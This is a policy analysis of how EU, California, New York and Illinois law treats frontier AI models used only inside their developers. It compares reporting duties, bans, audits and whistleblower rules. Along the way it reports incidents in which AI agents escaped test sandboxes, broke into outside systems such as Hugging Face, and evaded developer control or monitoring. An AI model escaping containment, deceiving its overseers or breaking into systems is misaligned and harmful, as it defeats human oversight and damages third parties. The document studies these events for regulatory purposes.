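The Commission learned early that informal requests have limits. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had hacking abilities that posed a global threat to cybersecurity. Instead of releasing it publicly, the company gave a preview version to a small group of mainly American companies so that they could fix weaknesses in their software first. The group included Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*).

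Other companies were using Mythos Preview, so it was not a purely internal model. But the AI Act applies when a model is placed on the Union market, and giving a model to American companies for use in the United States does not meet that condition. European banks and governments were exposed to any danger the model created but could not test their defences against it.

On 6 May officials from the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, discussed Mythos with a committee of the European Parliament. Anthropic declined to attend, reportedly because it was invited at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told the committee that talks with the company had not led to access. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, reports that Sioli gave two reasons for optimism: Anthropic would come under the office's jurisdiction in August if it wanted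 to operate in the EU, and it had signed the code. Sioli hoped that if the company released Mythos to the general public, it would first take all the precautions in the code.

That expectation was modest, because it concerned what Anthropic would do by the time of a public release. The code's commitments on risk, security and incidents go further, applying during development and use regardless of how many European customers a model has. Signing the code could therefore be a reason to expect safety work on Mythos even if Anthropic never offered the model in Europe. But signing did not give the Commission a right to use Mythos, and a Model Report was due only once Anthropic placed the model on the EU market.

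Five days later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission had been trying for weeks to get access to Mythos and had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. By then OpenAI was offering the AI Office its own cybersecurity model, ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber. Regnier said that once the office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if it needed it. The law did not clearly guarantee this. The office could certainly demand access if Anthropic placed Mythos on the EU market, but otherwise the company could have contested a demand.

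Besides Anthropic, another obstacle was the White House, which Schaefer reports opposed wider access on security grounds. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic might also want to use only the best outside testers and minimize the risk of a leak. He considered the British government's AI Security Institute a proven tester but thought the EU's AI Office had yet to prove itself.

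Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). In June the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models, and lifted the restriction after the company addressed the government's concerns. Sometime before August, Anthropic offered ENISA access.

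Anthropic sent a member of its technical staff, Donny Greenberg, to a second parliamentary hearing on 14 July. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the company's programme for finding software weaknesses had by then grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Participants had found over 10,000 weaknesses in the programme's first month. If the company supplied Mythos to even one business partner for use in the EU, it probably placed the model on the Union market, because the Act does not require a public launch or payment.

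Sioli told the same hearing that a new EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI would provide a blueprint for organising access to such models and choosing trusted users. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU now had access.

The EU eventually got what it wanted, but a system for testing models before they cause harm cannot depend on months of negotiation. The delay would have been more serious if Anthropic had told nobody about Mythos. European officials knew what to ask for only because the company had announced the model and its abilities.

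### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers of the most advanced models prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies and said that some providers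 had received no request because they were already in close contact with the Commission. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

The questions about theft apply to an internal model as much as to a released one. So does the question of whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which Virkkunen mentioned in October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that this was part of the security questions. The questions about monitoring use after release do not cover internal use, even though a company could monitor its own staff and agents far more closely than its customers.

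If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. On 11 September Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (roughly, "EU threatens AI providers with model recall"; Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU. This matters because a recall can only bring back a version that somebody in the EU has received.

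The Commission told Soares that providers must manage systemic risk from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report required by the Act after the incident. If the report was legally due, an accident during testing can trigger a duty to report even when the developer has not released the model.

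Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing, because the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the powers are sufficient and that the office needs political backing, money and expertise to use them. But he described the power to restrict or recall models as applying to dangerous ones "placed on the EU market", which leaves open whether it covers models still being tested.

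By October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific, formal requests about incidents in which their agents broke into outside organisations, including the Hugging Face break-in. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office found these insufficient. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page records a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

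The Commission then asked both companies for more detail. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions show that an information request can cover details of a company's internal work, well beyond how it treats its customers.

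By 6 December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or a fine. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's research exemptions.

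The Commission's case would be strongest if the models were new versions of ones already on the EU market, because its guidelines treat a model and its later versions as a single model with continuing duties. Both companies have also signed the code, so they would struggle to argue that risk assessment begins only at release. But if a model was new and its developer intended it purely for research, the exclusion in Article 3(63) is a serious defence, and signing a voluntary code cannot remove it. A fine based on such a model would give the company reason to take the question to the Court of Justice.

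## California's law on frontier models and internal use

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that never leaves its developer. California's law is clearer on this point because it explicitly mentions internal use. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage the risks of using their own models internally, and to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of those risks. But SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and it gives no official the power to stop a company from running a dangerous model internally.

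### Who is covered, and what counts as deployment

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company can qualify as a frontier developer, and even as a large one, without releasing anything. It becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is considered large, and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

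The law refers to release as deployment, which it defines as making "a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying" or for combining with other software. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A developer can therefore give outside safety testers access to a model without deploying it, but letting even one ordinary customer use it is deployment. Under this definition, Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview in April 2026, because the companies that received it were using it to find weaknesses in their own software.

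The definition is less clear for corporate groups. The law does not define "third party", and it uses the term "affiliate" only in the revenue test. A developer that gives a model to a sister company could argue that it has not deployed the model.

"Catastrophic risk" has a wider definition. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster. Three of those four activities can take place before release. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

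- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

AI R&D automation is not on this list. A company could use its models to double the speed of its research, or to gain a dangerous amount of power over a few years, without creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The law covers those developments only if they could lead to a single incident of one of the listed kinds.

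### What triggers each duty

| Duty | Who has it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Becoming a large frontier developer, which can happen when training starts |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use assessments | Large frontier developers | Making an assessment; summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
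| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Discovering the incident |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Deployment |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Making the statement |
| Protect certain employees who report dangers | All frontier developers | Becoming a frontier developer |

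The framework is the company's public plan for managing catastrophic risk. It must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, three of which directly concern models that nobody outside the company has used. The company must explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft, how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

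The review before extensive internal use is the closest the law comes to the testing METR recommends. But the law does not define "extensively", so the developer can decide when the review is due. The law also sets no standard for what the review must find. The framework is legally binding because a separate provision requires the developer to comply with whatever it has written.

A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates California's response to disasters. The developer must state in the report whether the incident was associated with internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

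Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

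Only the fourth kind can be reportable before anyone suffers harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this law until it led to death, injury or a catastrophe.

The transparency report is the only one of these duties with a release trigger. A developer must publish it by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basics such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The public therefore gets an account of a particular model's risks only if the developer deploys that model.

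### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed his much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis for legislators, SB 1047 covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill would have required developers to hire independent auditors and to have safety protocols in place before training began, including the ability to shut a model down completely.

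SB 1047 also went further than SB 53 on internal use. The committee's July 2025 analysis describes it as prohibiting a developer from "releasing or using" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The September analysis describes the ban more briefly and mentions only release. A ban on use would have applied to the developer's own staff, whereas SB 53 only requires the developer to explain how it handles such risks.

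In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. The first objection is reasonable, since training computation is a rough measure of danger. The second applies poorly to internal research models, because a company can lose control of a model during a test even if it never deploys it in a high-risk setting such as a hospital, court or power station.

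Newsom then appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), set out a principle of "trust but verify". The September committee analysis quotes the report's argument that oversight has to cover internal testing as well as what a model produces for outsiders, because capable AI systems may learn to deceive and to circumvent oversight. The report added that rules on internal deployment are common for other high-risk technologies.

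SB 53 was a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster until July 2025, when Wiener expanded it into a transparency bill based on that report. The July version would have required large developers to publish their internal-use assessments online, with secrets removed, on a schedule stated in days. By September, amendments had narrowed this requirement and several other provisions.

| Provision | Earlier versions of SB 53 | Final law |
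|---|---|---|
| Internal-use assessments | Published, with redactions | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Theft of weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
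| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents |

In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic, however, supported the bill, arguing that without it, competition could push developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected to the confidential summaries. They considered quarterly reports unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them from the state.

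That warning deserves some weight, because an account of how a model evades its developer's monitoring could help an attacker. This is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but a much weaker one for limiting what officials can do with them.

### How strong the internal-use duties are

The law does not directly require developers to assess the risks of internal use. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of those risks, but this requirement alone would let a company that made no assessment send nothing. However, the company must also describe in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and then follow that description. If it commits to an assessment before each new model enters wide use, skipping one breaks the law, but a violation would be very hard to prove if it commits only to assess risks "where appropriate".

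A company can also change its promises. It must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The state does not have to approve the change, so SB 53 would make a weakened promise public but would not prevent it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a review by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels.

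The developer can also replace the default three-month reporting interval with "another reasonable schedule" by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The law does not explicitly allow the office to reject that schedule, though the Attorney General could presumably argue in court that it was unreasonable. Internal models now improve so quickly that even a quarterly summary could describe a noticeably weaker model than the one staff are using when the office receives it.

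The law also does not specify what a summary must contain, so a summary need not name the model, give test results or include the assessment itself. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours limited government, warns that the summaries could become a formality unless the state analyses and shares them in ways that improve regulators' understanding. This criticism is convincing, and the law makes such sharing difficult.

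The Office of Emergency Services must restrict internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The law expressly allows the office and the Attorney General to share incident reports and employees' reports with the governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not expressly allow them to share internal-use summaries. All three kinds of document are exempt from California's public records law. An alarming summary is not in itself a violation, and the office cannot order further tests or tell the company to stop using the model.

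The ban on false statements gives the summaries some value. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and the wording does not limit this to public statements. A company that hid a serious danger in its summary could face a penalty, unless it had acted reasonably and in good faith. But somebody would first have to discover that the summary was misleading. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an American advocacy group, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions.

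The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. It applies only to large frontier developers, for which $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. OpenAI's heaviest internal users reportedly spend $23,000 a day on computing, a rate at which one employee would spend $1 million in about six weeks. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost of training for a first offence, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. A $1 million penalty can still hurt a company's reputation, but it is unlikely to change a decision about a model worth billions.

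### Who can warn the state

When a model has no customers, employees may be the only people who see it behave badly, so their reports matter more. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

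If an employee proves that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. Courts can also order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

The definition of a covered employee weakens the law's whistleblower protections because it includes only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Outside contractors hired to test models do not qualify. An engineer who works with a research agent all day and notices it hiding what it does may not qualify either.

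Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. But SB 53 sets few standards that a dangerous internal use could break, so an engineer may see something alarming but legal. The working group had suggested in its report that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports about a broader range of risks, because an action can be dangerous and break company policy without breaking any law.

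The law gives covered employees considerable protection, which may matter more than the official summaries. The state can share an employee's report with other authorities, including the federal government, but has no express permission to share the company's own account of the same danger.

### What the first year showed

The state has published little about what developers have told it. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page invites companies to submit incident reports and internal-use summaries confidentially, but gives no figures for either. From January 2027 the office must produce an anonymised annual report on critical safety incidents, but the law requires no similar report on the internal-use summaries.

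In an early dispute, reported by Fortune (2026) in February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The same problem would arise with promises about internal use, but outsiders would have much less evidence for an accusation.

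The break-in at Hugging Face in July was a much harder test of the law. KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose it, partly because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation the company was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer and subvert its controls, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack.

The other conditions are harder to meet. LawAI, a legal research organisation, found that three of the four categories of incident did not apply to the break-in and that the fourth was doubtful. The agents exploited a flaw in an internal service and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. A regulator would have to decide whether that was deception or simply hacking, and whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

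California took the narrower view and said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law also did not cover incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta got into outside organisations' systems. Wiener had defended SB 53 as a strong law in July, but by September he said Newsom should have signed SB 1047. The governor's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

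Narrowing the bill in 2025 probably affected whether the law covered the break-in. The July 2025 version covered any loss of control that damaged property, and it covered deception whether or not the deception showed increased catastrophic risk. Hugging Face or the state could have argued that the break-in met one of those tests.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers.

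OpenAI's definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would not cover the July incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure, because the victim was not a third party. In the last days of the legislative session, the company separately asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, which could address that risk.

In September Newsom signed two other laws. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Auditors under these laws could provide the outside checks that legislators removed from SB 53, but SB 53 still does not require developers to hire one.

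Investigators have so far learned about internal incidents mainly by other means. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and a subpoena served on OpenAI in late September. In November the state sued OpenAI, citing unfair-competition and nuisance law on the complaint's first page. According to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if some of those incidents were minor, a reporting law meant to reveal emerging dangers should capture the pattern.

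In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published that month, Scott Singer and colleagues defend the law as a critical first step. They argue that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, so the state should let companies design their own safety practices, then check what they report and use the evidence to write better laws. They also conclude that California needs stronger independent evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

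The paper's authors know the law well but are not detached from it. Cuéllar helped lead the governor's working group and has since joined Anthropic, and another author now works at the Office of Emergency Services. This makes the paper's list of gaps more persuasive than its praise. Legislators weakened SB 53 in two of those areas, independent evaluation and incident reporting, shortly before passing it, and the bill never covered the third.

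### The hypothetical model in California

If training the hypothetical model takes 90 days at a steady pace, the model passes 10^26 operations on day 30. The law covers the developer from the first day because the developer already intends to exceed the threshold. The table assumes that the developer assesses the risks of internal use when staff begin using the model, and reports every three months.

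| Duty under SB 53 | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Framework in place | From the start of training | From the start of training |
| Review before extensive internal use | Around 1 March 2027, depending on the framework | Around 1 March 2027, depending on the framework |
| First summary of internal-use risks | By about 1 June 2027 | By about 1 June 2027 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 15 days of discovery |
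| Public transparency report | By 1 September 2027 | Never |

California's SB 53 therefore applies in March 2027. The EU AI Act probably does not apply then, because only staff in California have access. Nothing changes under SB 53 when colleagues in the EU office gain access on 1 April. SB 53 also treats the two versions alike until September, which is an improvement on a pure release trigger.

The state would still know little, because the June summary could describe the model in a few sentences or combine it with several others without naming it. In version B, the public might never learn that the model exists. Even if the developer reported in the summary that the model had repeatedly evaded monitoring, SB 53 would let the developer keep using it as long as the developer was following its own framework.

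## New York, Illinois and the bills before Congress

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version was stricter than California's law and would have forbidden large developers to use certain models, even in-house. Lawmakers replaced it in March 2026 with one based on California's law. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026, and members of Congress have since proposed federal rules, some of which would apply before a model is released.

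### The ban that New York passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version the legislature passed, barred large developers from any deployment that carried "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". In California's law, "deploy" means giving outsiders access. New York's definition also included the words "to use a frontier model", so a developer's own use counted as deployment.

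Under the definition's exceptions, a developer did not deploy a model by training or developing it, by evaluating it or other frontier models, or by complying with the law. Using a model to automate AI R&D probably fit none of these. The development exception covered only "the frontier model", meaning the one in use, whereas the evaluation exception also covered "other frontier models". On that wording, a developer that asked its best model to write training code for a successor would have deployed the best model. The developer could have replied that the successor was a new version of the same model, and the act had no test for distinguishing a new version from a new model.

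Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. The harm could result from a developer's "use, storage, or release" of the model.

Before deploying a model, a large developer also had to publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The protocol had to describe how the company would test whether the model could evade control, or could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. No state law now in force or about to take effect explicitly requires a test for the second danger. Because a developer's own use of a model counted as deployment, the company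 would have had to do all this before its staff began relying on the model, which is roughly what METR recommends.

The ban had weaknesses. The act did not define "unreasonable risk", no official had to approve a model, and the developer would have been the first to judge whether its own model posed such a risk. The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a violation, but only after finding out about the internal use.

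Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a fair criticism of the term "unreasonable risk", but it does not explain why a developer's own use had to be removed from the definition of "deploy", which was one of the more specific parts of the bill.

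### What New York lost and gained

Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, defines "deploy" as California does and no longer contains the ban. Lawmakers copied most of the rest from SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the list of subjects that a developer's framework must cover.

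| For a model used only in-house | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer's own use count as deployment? | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Use that creates an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Safety plan | Due before use | Due from the start of training, and must cover internal use |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | None | Every three months |
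| Theft of weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or injury, or in catastrophic harm |
| Court orders against violations | Yes | None in the act itself |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also lists an annual outside audit and whistleblower protections among the provisions that the amendments removed, but neither was in the text that the legislature passed in June 2025.

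The narrower definition of an incident may matter as much as the missing ban. The 2025 version covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and the critical failure of a developer's technical controls. In either case, the event had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The definition did not exclude incidents during tests. OpenAI would probably have had to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, since its agents left the environment meant to contain them and broke into another company. The amended act uses California's definition, and California decided that the attack did not meet it, though New York could interpret the same words differently.

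New York did improve on its model in several ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises New York's banks and insurers, and gives it more control over internal-use summaries than California's emergency office has:

- A developer that wants a schedule other than every three months needs the office's agreement.
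- The office may share the summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.
- It can write regulations, and may consider additional reporting requirements.

The power to write regulations is probably the most valuable of these. New York's act copies SB 53's vague wording on extensive internal use and the content of summaries, but its office could use this power to clarify both without waiting for the legislature.

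Sharing New York's confidential safety reports could help other states too. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York send the reports over a platform that financial regulators already use.

The amended act has no equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out. Anyone, including an employee, can report an incident to the office, but the act does not protect employees who report from retaliation, which is a serious omission for internal models.

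### A filing before development

New York's most unusual rule applies to development. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even partly, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

The statement lists the company's names, its main address and New York offices, its major owners and three contacts. From this, the state learns who is building frontier models, but not what they are building or how dangerous it might be. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus whatever it owes towards the office's costs. A full year of penalties comes to about $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million.

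The filing could still become more useful, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which could be read as letting the office ask for more than the listed items. If the office asked each developer whether it was running unreleased frontier models, and for what purpose, it would have an early warning that California lacks. A developer might object that the legislature intended only a register of companies, and the listed items partly support that objection.

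### Where the model is, and where the money comes from

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such express limit. The RAISE Act would therefore cover the hypothetical model described earlier, which staff in California start using on 1 March 2027, only if some of its development, deployment or operation also took place in New York.

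If the developer trains and runs the model outside New York and has no staff there, the act never applies in version B. In version A, it begins to apply on 1 September, when the developer releases the model to the American public, including New Yorkers. For this developer, a law with duties at the development stage works much like one with a release trigger. The act's 2025 version had the same geographical limit, so its ban would not have applied to internal use in California either.

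The result changes if the developer has engineers in Manhattan who start using the model on 1 March. The model would then arguably be operating partly in New York, although the developer might respond that it operates wherever the servers are. If the act applied, the developer would need a disclosure statement and a framework by 1 March under both versions, and its first summary would be due by about 1 June. Under the 2025 version, the developer would also be breaking the law if the engineers' use created an unreasonable risk.

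Another limit is the revenue threshold. In all three states, the main duties on internal use apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates. In practice, this threshold can act as a release trigger, because AI companies earn most of their revenue by giving customers access to models. A company that keeps every model to itself may sell very little, however much it has raised from investors, so it could train one of the world's most capable models without having to produce a framework or a summary. New York's first version avoided this problem by defining a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such training.

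The RAISE Act 2.0, which state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced at the end of October 2026, would bring back a spending test (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*). It would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years, partly to include well-funded companies with no public product.

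The bill would also require developers to report every quarter how much of their AI research is automated, including whether they use models to speed up the development of later ones. They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research. State-licensed examiners would check developers' safety practices and risk assessments. The state could limit the computing power a developer uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

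These powers would cover a model that nobody outside the company has used. They go well beyond the 2025 ban, under which officials had to wait for evidence of a violation. But a computing limit would be difficult to apply, because officials would have to decide how much computing is safe for research they do not fully understand, and a company could move the work to another state. The bill had not become law by early December.

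New York is still building the office that would use such powers, known as DIGIT. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire in September, just over three months before the act takes effect. DIGIT has since opened registration for large developers, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Governor Hochul has raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch", and Wilson (2026), in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State address*, reports that AI will feature in her next annual address to the legislature.

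### Illinois and its outside audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315) in early July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definitions and thresholds as closely following those of the other two states. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a national standard built from state laws, which it calls "reverse federalism".

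In Illinois, as in California, developing a model probably triggers the duty to have a framework, because Illinois appears to have adopted California's definition of a frontier developer. LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315*, does not mention a separate pre-development filing like New York's. A developer must cover the risks of internal use in its framework and publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

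Large developers must also send regular summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to Illinois's emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unlike New York, Illinois protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

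The Illinois law's main innovation is a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster calls this a safety audit of frontier models, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it more narrowly as an audit of a developer's compliance. The difference matters because a compliance auditor can check whether a company made the internal-use assessments promised in its framework and sent summaries of them to the state, without having to decide whether the model is safe enough for staff to use.

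Even a narrow audit would provide the systematic check that California's law lacks, and it would be most valuable for checking internal use, which outsiders cannot see. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as part of a broader move from self-reporting to independent verification. But a company can make its audits easy to pass by writing a vague framework.

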